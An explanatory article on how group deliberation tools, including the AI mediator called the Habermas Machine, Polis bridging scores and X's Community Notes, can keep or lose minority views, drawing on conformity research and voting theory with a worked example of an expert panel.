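# AI deliberation tools that preserve minority views instead of converging on consensus

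## What it means for a group tool to keep a minority view

Deliberation tools are procedures and software that help a group turn many opinions into a usable result. Expert panels, citizens' assemblies and online consultations rely on them, and some now run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and write text. Many of these tools search for common ground, a statement that members with different views can all accept. Others try to keep minority views in the final result. A minority view, or dissent, is a position that fewer members hold than the leading one, regardless of their ethnicity or other identity.

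Suppose a minister asks ten experts how likely a certain catastrophe is over a fixed period. Nine answer 0.1% and the tenth answers 20%. Averaging the answers would give the minister a number that none of the experts believes. Even a full list of the answers wouldn't explain why one expert puts the risk 200 times as high as the others do. The tenth expert may have read an accident report that the others haven't seen, may have misread the question, or may have a long record of false alarms. These possibilities call for very different responses, and the minister can't tell from the numbers alone which is true.

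Now suppose the ten experts meet before they report, and the tenth then reports 1%. This is convergence, the narrowing of stated views in a group, whether or not anyone's private view has changed. It can be good or bad, depending on what happened in the meeting.

### Why stated views narrow

People move toward a group's view for at least two reasons. Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* gave them the names psychologists still use. Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence about reality. If nine qualified colleagues all say 0.1%, the tenth expert would be foolish to ignore them. Normative influence means conforming to what others expect, for example to avoid ridicule or out of a sense of obligation. An expert can lower an estimate for that reason without learning anything about the catastrophe.

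In the classic experiment on this pressure, reported in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), one student sat in a classroom with a group of others, usually seven to nine, who were secretly working for the experimenter. Each person in turn said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line, with the real subject answering second to last. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, the whole majority gave the same wrong answer, off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. Students in a control group, who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, got 0.7% of these comparisons wrong. The 123 students who faced a majority got 36.8% wrong. About a quarter of them never gave in, and about another quarter gave in on eight or more of the twelve.

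Later experiments have replicated Asch's result, though his figure is on the high side. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%. In their own experiment with 210 people in Bern, the rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% when correct answers earned money. On political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, they found 38% conformity.

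The conditions that break this pressure matter more for tool design. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes further trials in which a single opponent hardly moved anyone (3.6% errors), two opponents produced 13.6% errors, three produced 31.8%, and larger majorities added little. A single ally who answered truthfully cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. Errors also dropped, to 9%, when the other dissenter was even more wrong than the majority. So a dissenter can be mistaken and still help the group, because other people then feel freer to report what they see. But when the ally joined the majority after six trials, subjects gave in about as often as if they had never had one.

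Deutsch and Gerard ran their own version, with three confederates and 24 trials on which the others answered wrongly. Subjects made 7.1 errors on average when they sat face to face with the others, and 5.9 when partitions hid everyone and they answered by pressing a button. The researchers told some of the hidden subjects that they formed a team and that the most accurate teams would win theater tickets. Those subjects averaged 12.5 errors. Writing down their own answer before hearing the others helped subjects most. It cut face-to-face errors to 1.7, even though nobody collected the sheets of paper.

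Groups can also go wrong when nobody feels any pressure. In an information cascade, a sensible person does best to follow earlier choices and disregard their own private information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains this using people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private hint that is right with probability *p*, somewhat better than a coin toss, and sees earlier people's choices but not their hints.

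Ann goes first and follows her hint. Bob can work out Ann's hint from her choice. If his own hint agrees, he does as she did; if it conflicts, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. Say both adopt. Carol now knows that Ann's hint was favorable and that Bob's probably was, so she adopts even if her own hint is unfavorable. Her choice therefore tells the next person nothing, and everyone after her is in the same position. The chance that such a herd ends up on the right choice is

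*p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)).

Suppose a thousand people choose in turn, each with a private hint that is right 60% of the time, and they can see each other's choices but not each other's hints. They have about a 63% chance of settling on the right answer, barely better than one person alone. If they could also see each other's hints, they would almost certainly settle on the right answer.

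Cascades in this model rest on so little evidence that even a modest piece of new public information can overturn them. They generally don't form when people can choose from a continuous range of answers, because small differences in private information then show up in what people do. That's a reason for panels to ask experts for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

Discussion often fails to bring out evidence that only some members have, because groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to pick the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones. His two rivals had four of each, and the rest of every profile was neutral. When all four members read everything, 83% of the groups chose A.

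In the other groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, a different two for each person. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, in which the group as a whole holds the full case for A but no single member does. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the researchers had warned them that other members might know things they didn't. After the discussion, members remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most had known those points all along.

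The seven groups that chose A each happened to start with at least two members who already favored him. A lone supporter never persuaded the group. Disagreement alone didn't help either, since groups chose A no more often when the material split members between the two weaker candidates. The participants were students judging imaginary candidates with nothing at stake, and "best" only meant having the most good points. But Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found the same mechanism when they had groups of three work out which of two professors was up for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on information that all three members had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision.

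### Persuasion and compliance

The tenth expert began the discussion with an estimate of 20% and ended it at 1%. If the others explained that the accident report concerned a design nobody uses any more, the change is persuasion, and the panel's answer has improved. If the expert still believes 20% and just got tired of arguing, the change is compliance, which means stating the majority's view while privately keeping one's own. The minister then reads ten low numbers and cannot tell that one of them isn't what the expert believes.

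Some of the students Asch interviewed had concluded that they must be wrong, since everybody else saw the lines differently. Others saw the lines correctly, knew the majority was mistaken, and went along so as not to stand out. In a variation with 14 subjects who wrote their answers while the majority spoke aloud, errors fell to 12.5%, about a third of the usual rate. This suggests that much of the yielding depended on having to answer aloud. The variation doesn't fully separate the two reasons for yielding, though, because nearly all of these subjects assumed the experimenter would compare their written answers with the majority's.

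A person can partly accept a group's view and also go along with it in public more than they believe it. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 21 women judged shades of gray on a numerical scale after hearing three confederates' answers. The women answered sometimes aloud and sometimes by typing a number the others couldn't see. They showed some influence in private and more in public, and the difference grew when the majority went from two to three. The sample is small, but it suggests that the drop from 20% to 1% in the panel could be due partly to argument and partly to embarrassment, and the expert may not be able to say how much of each.

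Persuasion doesn't always improve a person's view. The students who sincerely decided that their eyes had deceived them were persuaded by the number of people who disagreed with them, without hearing any reasons, and they were wrong. A useful record from a deliberation tool therefore includes at least each person's view before and after the discussion, along with any argument they give for changing it. The final number alone doesn't show who changed their mind or why.

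### The case for consensus

Agreement can still be useful. The minister has to make a decision, such as whether to license the plant or order the evacuation, and ten separate essays don't show her which option to choose.

Agreement also helps people live with a decision. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, review research on deliberative forums and report that participants learn a good deal, become more tolerant of opposing views and change their minds in response to evidence. Citizens are also more willing to accept outcomes they dislike when they think the process was fair and included everyone. This supports deliberation more strongly than it supports unanimity, because a person can have a fair hearing and still dissent at the end.

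The strongest argument for consensus is that most outlying views are wrong. Deutsch and Gerard remark that if the experimenter had not rigged Asch's experiment, a person with closed eyes could have safely staked their life on the others' unanimous judgment. The cascade model allows a rough calculation. If ten people whose hints are each right 60% of the time answer a yes-or-no question independently and split nine to one, the odds that the nine are right are about 26 to 1, or 96%. A tool that gave the lone dissenter's answer as much weight as the majority's would do harm most of the time.

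But the calculation holds only if people answer independently. If the same ten people answer one after another, each seeing the earlier choices, they are right only about 63% of the time even when all ten agree. A decision-maker who sees nine matching answers needs to know how they came to match before treating them as nine pieces of evidence. Asch held that society needs consensus, but that consensus is worth having only when each person contributes from their own experience and insight.

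### What a tool has to keep

A group can settle on an answer and act on it while keeping the dissent on record. A tool preserves dissent if its final output still contains the minority's position, its reasons and its strength. Any of these can be lost separately. Suppose a minister consults ten experts about the risk of a catastrophe, and one disagrees with the other nine. If she reads that "the experts consider the catastrophe very unlikely", she doesn't learn that anyone disagreed. If she reads that "one expert disagreed", she doesn't learn what the disagreement is about. "One expert fears that the backup system would fail together with the main one" gives her a reason she can send an engineer to check, but not the expert's estimate of the risk, and she would treat 1% very differently from 20%. "Estimates ranged from 0.1% to 20%" gives her the probabilities, but not how many experts support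 the high figure.

Keeping all of this takes three kinds of work, and a tool may be good at one and useless at another.

- **Surfacing** means getting the view out of its holder's head and in front of the group, preferably before anyone has heard the majority. The sheet of paper in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment did this.
- **Steelmanning** means stating the view in the strongest form its holders would accept. In the hidden-profile groups, surfacing one member's opinion would not have been enough, since each held just two of A's eight good points. Somebody had to put the whole case together.
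- **Tracking** means keeping the view on record over time, with its date and its probability, and noting who has changed their mind and why. The panel shows why the record needs some detail. Even the tenth expert thinks the catastrophe will probably not happen, so a quiet decade would fit both 0.1% and 20%. The record has to include the earlier warning signs that each side expects to see or not to see.

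LLMs don't do any of this by default. Enríquez and colleagues note that minority viewpoints are often underrepresented both in the text that models learn from and in the summaries they write. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, warns that AI mediators may optimize too hard for agreement, and proposes a score for what he calls erasure. To compute it, the software takes each criticism flagged as important, finds the clause in the draft summary that most resembles it, and adds a penalty that is larger when the resemblance is weaker or the criticism is more important. The score and the endorsement the draft is likely to win are both terms in a weighted sum, so somebody has to decide how much agreement the group should give up to keep a dissenting point.

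The proposal has not been tested on real groups, and a draft can score well on resemblance while misrepresenting a view. For example, a draft that mentions "exaggerated fears about the backup system" would resemble the tenth expert's warning quite closely but dismiss it. Zaghouani's plan has a simpler safeguard for such cases. Participants can challenge any clause they think misrepresents them, normally up to three times per round, and members of underrepresented opinion groups get extra challenges.

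## Systems that write one statement for the whole group

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind. It takes each group member's opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and writes a short statement meant to win the whole group's endorsement. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who made free argument among equals central to the theory of democracy. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

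### How the Habermas Machine works

The group usually has five members, who never talk to each other. The machine works like a mediator who meets each party separately and then proposes a text to all of them. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

1. Each member spends five minutes privately writing an opinion, usually with reasons. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
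3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats this simulated election with fresh candidates until it has four winners.
5. The members themselves rank the four statements, and the Schulze method picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement. The machine produces revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the members rank those too.
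7. Members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model, further trained for this task. The writing model learned from statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model learned from their rankings. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, points to the simulated election as the part that did most to produce statements people endorsed.

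Suppose the ten experts use the machine to advise the minister on whether to license a plant. Nine write that she should, and the tenth objects that the backup system could fail together with the main one. Perhaps four of the 16 candidates mention the backup system. If the model predicts that the other nine will dislike those four, they lose the simulated election before any human reads them. The tenth expert can raise the objection again in the critique round, and some of the revised candidates will probably mention it. But these candidates also have to win elections in which nine of the ten voters think the plant is safe, so the warning stays in only if enough of the nine will accept it.

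### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus each time the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show how the machine would do against professionals.

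Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective than the human mediators' statements, but saw no difference in whether they included the minority view. A group that switched from an amateur mediator to the machine would therefore have no reason to expect better treatment of its dissenters.

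Groups agreed more after using the machine. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the minority's share of the group from the majority's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so this rise is equivalent to roughly one such move in every five rounds. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

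In a control experiment, 75 groups read and rated each other's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their agreement didn't change. The shared statement therefore seems to have affected people's views in a way that reading separate opinions did not. The AI may not be essential to this effect, since groups converged about as much when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

Participants' shifts toward the group's opinion could reflect persuasion or compliance. Members answered in private and never met, which removes much of the pressure that Asch's subjects felt, and in surveys they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They reported moving closer to the group's opinion after 30% of rounds and not changing after 60%. The researchers also found no evidence that people drifted toward the majority simply because they had read many statements that leaned that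 way. Still, dissenters can infer where most of the others stand from a statement presented as the group's opinion. Some of Asch's students sincerely changed their minds on that basis alone, and these experiments can't rule out that some participants did the same.

Opinions shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority. About 77% of rounds began with members on both sides. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Minorities still won people over fairly often, so the machine does not simply amplify the majority view.

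The researchers repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 UK residents, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Unlike real citizens' assemblies, this one didn't hear experts or gather evidence. The machine doesn't check facts, so a group of misinformed people may get a misinformed statement. Nobody will confirm the tenth expert's accident report or show that it's a misreading, so the other nine have little reason to change their votes.

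### Why a fair average can lose a warning

Tessler and colleagues also tried to measure how much the minority influenced the text. They used software that turns any passage into a list of 768 numbers, and drew a line in that space from "No, I disagree" to "Yes, I agree" for each question. Every opinion and every group statement then had a position on the line. The researchers modeled the statement's position as a weighted average of the members' positions:

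statement = *w* × minority + (1 − *w*) × majority.

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight *w* in the first statements was also 0.29. After the critiques, in which dissenters objected to the first draft, their weight rose to 0.36, more than their share of the group. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. In a further experiment, groups ranked revisions that used their critiques above revisions written without them, so they weren't just preferring the latest version. These results are good evidence that showing dissenters a draft and letting them respond helps them.

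But a position on a line is a single number, and a warning has content that one number can't hold. Place the majority at +1 (license the plant) and the minority at −1. A weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 0.42, and a weight of 0.36 puts it at 0.28. Two quite different sentences could both sit at 0.28:

- "We support licensing the plant, provided that safety remains the top priority."
- "We support licensing the plant once engineers have shown that the backup system cannot fail together with the main one."

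By this measure, both would give the minority more than its share, but the minister would learn what to check only from the second. The measure is also rough, because a person's position on the line accounted for only about 41% of the variation in how strongly people rated their agreement. The weights are averages over many groups, so even with a weight of 0.36, the minority may have had no influence in some of them.

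The researchers' way of identifying minorities can also miss disagreement about risk estimates. They counted people as a minority if they were on the opposite side of neutral from most of the group. If the ten experts were asked whether they agree that the catastrophe will happen, all ten would disagree, because even the tenth expert's estimate of 20% is well below even odds. The tenth expert's dissent would therefore not count as a minority view.

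### A voting rule that favors majorities

The Schulze method compares statements in pairs, counting how many members prefer each one to the other. A statement that beats every other statement wins. Sometimes no statement does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, where each chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. A statement wins if its strongest chain to every other statement is at least as strong as that statement's strongest chain back.

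Tessler and colleagues chose this rule because it keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when a language model writes many versions of the same statement. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), Chooi, Gölz and colleagues object that the rule is majoritarian and will override a large minority to satisfy a slight majority. They argue that the 2024 experiments showed only that minorities had influence on average, and that a tool meant to find common ground should guarantee it in every group.

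Suppose a panel of ten splits six to four over three statements:

- A: "License the plant now."
- B: "License the plant after a test of the backup system."
- C: "Do not license the plant."

Suppose ten people rank three candidate statements. Six rank them A, B, C, and four rank them C, B, A. Statement A beats each of the others by six votes to four, so it wins under the Schulze method, although four members rank it last. B loses even though nobody ranks it last and most people would call it the common ground.

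The Schulze method's protection against near-copies can backfire. Chooi and colleagues imagine a language model that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, the method in effect treats them as a single option, and the insult can win with the support of a slight majority.

### The right to block a statement

As a remedy, Chooi and colleagues propose using the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It consists of the statements that no coalition of voters can block, and larger coalitions have more power to block. A coalition that makes up a share *s* of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set contains more than a share 1 − *s* of all the alternatives.

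In the panel that split six to four, the four opponents make up 0.4 of the members, so to block an alternative they must all prefer more than 0.6 of the alternatives to it. They all prefer B and C to A, which is two thirds of the alternatives, so they can block A. The other six can block C in the same way. Nobody can block B, because each side prefers only one alternative to it. The core therefore contains only B, the compromise.

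Smaller minorities can block fewer statements. Three of ten members can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the statements to it. With ten statements, that means at least eight, so the three can block their two least favorites if they agree on which those are. A lone dissenter among ten must prefer more than 90% of the statements to the one being blocked. That is impossible with ten statements, since nobody can prefer a statement to itself, but with twenty the dissenter can block their least favorite. The table gives the number of statements a minority can block if its members rank everything the same way.

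| Objectors in a panel of ten | 4 statements | 10 statements | 16 statements | 20 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Members of a Habermas Machine group vote on only four statements at a time, so switching to the proportional veto core would not help a lone dissenter at that stage. It would help a little in the simulated election, which has 16 statements.

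Chooi and colleagues prove that a simple procedure is very likely to find a statement in the core or close to it. The software draws many statements from a language model, then repeatedly picks a member at random and removes the remaining statement that member likes least, until one is left. They also prove that the number of draws needed depends only on how close to the core the group wants to get, not on the size of the group.

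The researchers also tested voting rules on six American political topics. An LLM played 100 voters with different backgrounds and wrote 100 statements, and each rule used only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The researchers measured each winner's distance from the core as the fraction of voters one would have to ignore in every coalition for no veto to succeed. On abortion, the hardest topic for most of the rules, the average was 0.1% for a rule designed to stay in the core, 1.1% for the Schulze method and 8.7% for plurality voting, which counts only first choices. On the other topics, the Schulze method stayed at or below 0.4%. Its ordinary results were therefore close to the core, and the objection to it is about what it allows in a badly divided group. The voters were simulated, but the rules ranked in the same order on data from real elections.

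The same study suggests that it is risky to skip the voting and ask an LLM for common ground. The LLM's statements did quite well with a mixed population. But when all the simulated voters were conservatives, the statements it wrote about abortion after reading 20 of theirs missed the core by 23% on average, compared with 18% for a statement chosen at random from the group. Chooi and colleagues had expected some such failure, because developers train LLMs to suit the general public. An LLM may also misjudge what a panel of specialists could agree on, since specialists differ from the general public too.

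The proportional veto core protects people from having a statement they detest issued in their name, but it doesn't guarantee that a warning appears in the text. Suppose the machine writes twenty candidates for the ten experts, and only one includes the warning about the backup system. The tenth expert can block one of the other nineteen, which leaves eighteen without the warning. Any one of the other nine experts who finds the warning alarmist and ranks that candidate last can block it.

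A voting rule also can't choose a statement that the machine never wrote. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original system had no special mechanism for producing varied candidates and only made sure that they weren't exact duplicates. They suggest that the set of candidates should reflect the group's opinions in proportion. If one person in ten were an expert, one or two of the 16 candidates would reflect the expert's opinion.

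A lone dissenter would have more influence under a rule that considers only the least satisfied member. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a method that builds a statement piece by piece and searches for the best outcome for that person. If the tenth expert rejects any statement that omits the backup system, the statement has to mention it, however many others disagree. But a member with unreasonable demands gets the same power. Tessler and colleagues point out that such methods have to compare how strongly different people feel, which may reward exaggeration.

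### Objections to consensus as the goal

Other critics think a better voting rule wouldn't fix the main problem. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design treats agreement as necessary. A group using the machine can't finish by recognizing that its members hold irreconcilable positions, because the procedure always ends with a winning statement. Members write twice and rank twice, but they never have to defend an opinion to someone who disagrees with it.

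Palomo Hernández also thinks that the designers of the Habermas Machine misread Habermas. For Habermas, people in a discussion have to be open to agreement, but they may well fail to reach it, and every outcome stays open to challenge. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) write that consensus is a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not its purpose. They call the machine's procedure "deliberation without citizens" and argue that participants change their minds because of a calculation of what people will find acceptable, rather than an exchange of arguments.

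That last charge is overstated, because participants gave reasons for their opinions and some of those reasons reached other members through the group statements. But members saw only the reasons the machine selected. The tenth expert can't ask the other nine why they aren't worried about the backup system, and the nine can't ask to see the accident report. Members who can't question each other have few ways to bring out the kind of unshared evidence that the hidden-profile groups missed.

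Henrik Skaug Sætra, who researches the ethics of technology, adds in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that the experiments measured agreement and endorsement but not whether people came to trust or respect their opponents. He fears that the system is a "consensus machine". Participants considered its statements less biased than those of human mediators, and he worries that people will examine a text less critically if they see it as neutral. This could especially hurt dissenters, who can accuse a human mediator of taking sides but may find it harder to persuade others that a machine has left something out. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement an automatic consensus generator produces, how morally inclusive it is, and what idea of rationality it assumes.

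AI can also help a group without replacing its discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Revel (2026) had 1,173 Americans deliberate in 391 small groups. Some first talked with a chatbot that helped them think through their own views without steering them. Their groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of discussion quality than groups that had done no such reflection, and 0.27 higher than groups whose members had reflected alone. The benefit was largest where members disagreed, and people who had used the chatbot reported more empathy toward dissenting peers. These effects are modest, and they concern how people treat a dissenter during the discussion, not whether the dissent reaches the final report.

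In a 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues answer part of this criticism. They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. A group statement could therefore take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and members could endorse it as a fair account of their positions. They also note that the designers could replace the voting rule with one that amplifies minorities. They concede that members who never meet may not build trust, and that people with a stake in the result may misstate their opinions to influence it.

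A statement in that form could be useful to the minister: "All ten of us think the catastrophe unlikely. Nine put the risk at 0.1%. One puts it at 20%, because the backup system could fail together with the main one." It includes the minority's position, its reason and its strength. The original machine could in principle write this, but its training rewarded statements that people endorsed, and nine experts who consider the fear baseless may prefer a version without the last sentence. The reply shows that the machine can report disagreement, but offers nothing that would make it do so.

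Minority views become harder to preserve in a single statement as the group grows. Tessler and colleagues warn that a machine seeking endorsement from very large groups may produce short, bland statements. They propose working in layers. For a thousand residents, the machine would write a statement for each of 100 virtual tables of ten, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and then one for everybody. People could inspect the text at every level, so a dissenter could find out where a point had disappeared. But the point would have to survive three rounds of selection, and if it had an 80% chance of surviving each round, it would reach the final statement only about half the time.

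A more direct solution is to require dissent instead of letting the majority decide whether to include it. Zaghouani's untested plan would require every candidate statement to contain at least one minority criticism and a line naming the group's unresolved conflicts, so no version without them would come up for a vote. His software would also link each clause to the contributions behind it. To test a link, it would delete a contribution, rewrite the clause and check whether it changes. The tenth expert could then learn whether the accident report had any effect on the text. But a statement for a panel with three separate minorities could meet the requirement by including a criticism from only one of them. Designers can avoid this problem by letting the group return several statements, so that a large enough minority gets its own.

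## Platforms that rank and summarize thousands of opinions

A public consultation can bring in thousands of comments, far more than a minister will read. Some platforms rank the comments and show the top ones. Others produce a short list of statements that together represent the participants, or use an LLM to summarize the comments. Any of these methods can leave out a view held by one person in a hundred, though not always for the same reason.

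### How Polis ranks statements

The open-source platform Polis became known through a Taiwanese consultation on how to regulate Uber. It relies on bridging, which ranks content by approval across opposed groups instead of by total approval. In an example from Ovadya and Thorburn's *Bridging Systems* (2023), the post that both political parties like ranks first and the most divisive post ranks last.

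Polis participants see one short statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but can't reply to other people's. The software keeps the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Much of the table stays empty. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 Polis conversations with almost 6.9 million votes and found that participants had access to less than half of the statements.

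Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, describe what happens next. The software fills in the missing votes with estimates, then uses principal component analysis to place the participants on a flat map, where people who vote alike sit close together. A clustering method called k-means divides the map into groups. Polis then scores each statement with a formula that The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains (the project is the nonprofit behind Polis):

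score = the product, over all groups, of (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2).

The added 1 and 2 give a group that hasn't voted yet a neutral value of one half. Because the formula multiplies the groups' rates, a group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low even if everyone else supports it.

Suppose a thousand residents discuss the minister's plant, and the software sorts them into groups of 700 and 300. One of the statements is that the backup system failed two tests last year, which is true. The smaller group distrusts whoever ran the tests, and most of its members reject the statement.

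| Statement | Agree, group of 700 | Agree, group of 300 | Agree, everyone | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The backup system failed two tests last year." | 95% | 10% | 69.5% | 0.10 |
| "The operator should publish more safety data." | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

The statement about test failures would rank first by total approval, but bridging puts it well behind a milder statement that fewer people support. If the small group accepted the claim and the large group rejected it, the score would again be about 0.10. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a statement by the lowest approval rate in any group instead of the product of the groups' rates. It would rank the two statements in the same order, with 0.10 for the test failures and 0.60 for the milder statement.

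Bridging does give a lot of power to a minority that the software identifies as a group. Blair and colleagues show this for a population split into groups of 70% and 30%. If 60% of the population approves a statement, its Polis score is highest when the whole smaller group approves and only 43% of the larger group does. But this power depends on how the software groups people. Suppose ten of the thousand residents reject a statement that about 95% of the others accept. The statement scores 0.87 if the software puts the ten in with the group of 300, but 0.075 if it makes them a third group.

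Gelauff reports that the software can show only two to five groups. It also starts each round of clustering from the previous one, so nobody can reproduce the published groups from the votes alone. Whether ten people can block a statement may therefore depend on how the software happened to divide participants into groups.

A group that can block a statement may still be unable to get its own view noticed. If the ten residents warn that the backup system could fail together with the main one, and nobody else agrees, their warning scores below 0.0001. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain in *Polis* that the software shows a statement more often if it is new, builds consensus or helps to place people on the map. The warning gets a chance at first because it is new, but the software will probably show it less often once most people have voted against it.

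Blair and colleagues object to relying on a single division of participants into groups. To score a statement, they propose dividing participants into supporters and opponents of each other statement, then averaging the statement's success across all these divisions. In one version, the score depends on how much each pair of the statement's supporters disagrees about everything else. Their scores are more robust than Polis's when many votes are missing. The warning would still score low, because its ten supporters make only 45 pairs, while 600 supporters make almost 180,000.

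Besides reporting consensus, Polis lets participants read the comments most representative of each group, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*. The views of the group of 300 are therefore reported separately, in its members' own words. A warning from ten of those members probably won't appear, because it isn't typical of the group.

### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, uses bridging to decide which fact-checks to publish. Volunteers write short notes about misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note Helpful (1), Somewhat Helpful (0.5) or Not Helpful (0). The software then fits this model to all the ratings:

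predicted rating = *μ* + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note).

Here *μ* is a general average and *i*(rater) measures how generous a rater is. The *f* terms place raters and notes on a single line, which the software works out from who agrees with whom. This line largely follows left-right politics, so the product of the *f* terms accounts for people liking notes from their own side. What remains, *i*(note), is the note's score. The main conditions for publication are a score of at least 0.40 and an *f*(note) between −0.5 and 0.5 (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*).

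Suppose the two camps sit at +1 and −1, and *μ* and the raters' generosity add up to 0.2. Everyone in one camp rates a true note 1, and everyone in the other rates it 0. The model fits these ratings with *f*(note) = 0.5 and a score of 0.3, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0, so the note fails both conditions. With enough ratings, the result is practically the same even if the camp that likes the note makes up 90% of the raters. A note that both camps rate 0.7 on average gets a score of 0.5 and passes. X would publish the true note only if the camp that dislikes it rated it at least 0.2 on average.

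Many notes fail simply because too few people rate them. The software pulls scores toward zero, roughly as if every note had received nine extra ratings of no value. After *k* ratings, the average rating, adjusted for generosity and viewpoint, must reach

0.40 × (1 + 8.97/*k*).

That is 0.76 with ten ratings and 0.44 with a hundred. X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met all the main model's conditions except the score, and found that a third would have qualified if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44% got no eligible ratings after the first day.

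Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings in each camp are at least as strong as those of several notes that X has already published. In a replay of past data, this rule published 35,945 notes that X had not, and a sample of raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule published. The proposal would mainly help notes that lack ratings. It would do little for the true note in the example, because it still measures support and opposition in each camp separately.

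X is least likely to publish notes on contested topics. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analyzed 213 million ratings and found that X had published 27.2% of notes about scams, but 9.0% of those about COVID and vaccines and 6.7% of those about immigration. These figures don't show how many true notes X held back, since people may also write worse notes on divisive topics.

The same study found a second divide among raters, which Andreou and Sirivianos interpret as trust in institutions. A note about vaccines might satisfy people on the left and the right but not people who distrust health agencies. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that were least divisive on the second measure and 11.7% of those that were most divisive. Adding the second divide to X's model wouldn't be enough to get more of the divisive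 notes published, because their scores stay low. X would also have to change its rule for publishing notes, and requiring agreement across both divides would make publication even harder.

Raters may also have a reason to hide their disagreement. Since September 2022, contributors have gained standing when their ratings match the platform's eventual verdict on a note and lost it when they don't. Newcomers need enough standing to write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the smaller camp's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after the change, and that its members moved toward the center. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and those their viewpoints predicted fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

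This looks like compliance but doesn't prove it, because Twitter changed owners within weeks of the new policy and the notes people were rating may have changed too. Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest weighting raters by how steady their judgments are, after allowing for their viewpoint, instead of by how often they agree with the outcome. Their method predicted new ratings better than X's did. It preserves the influence of consistent dissenters, but also of raters who are consistently wrong.

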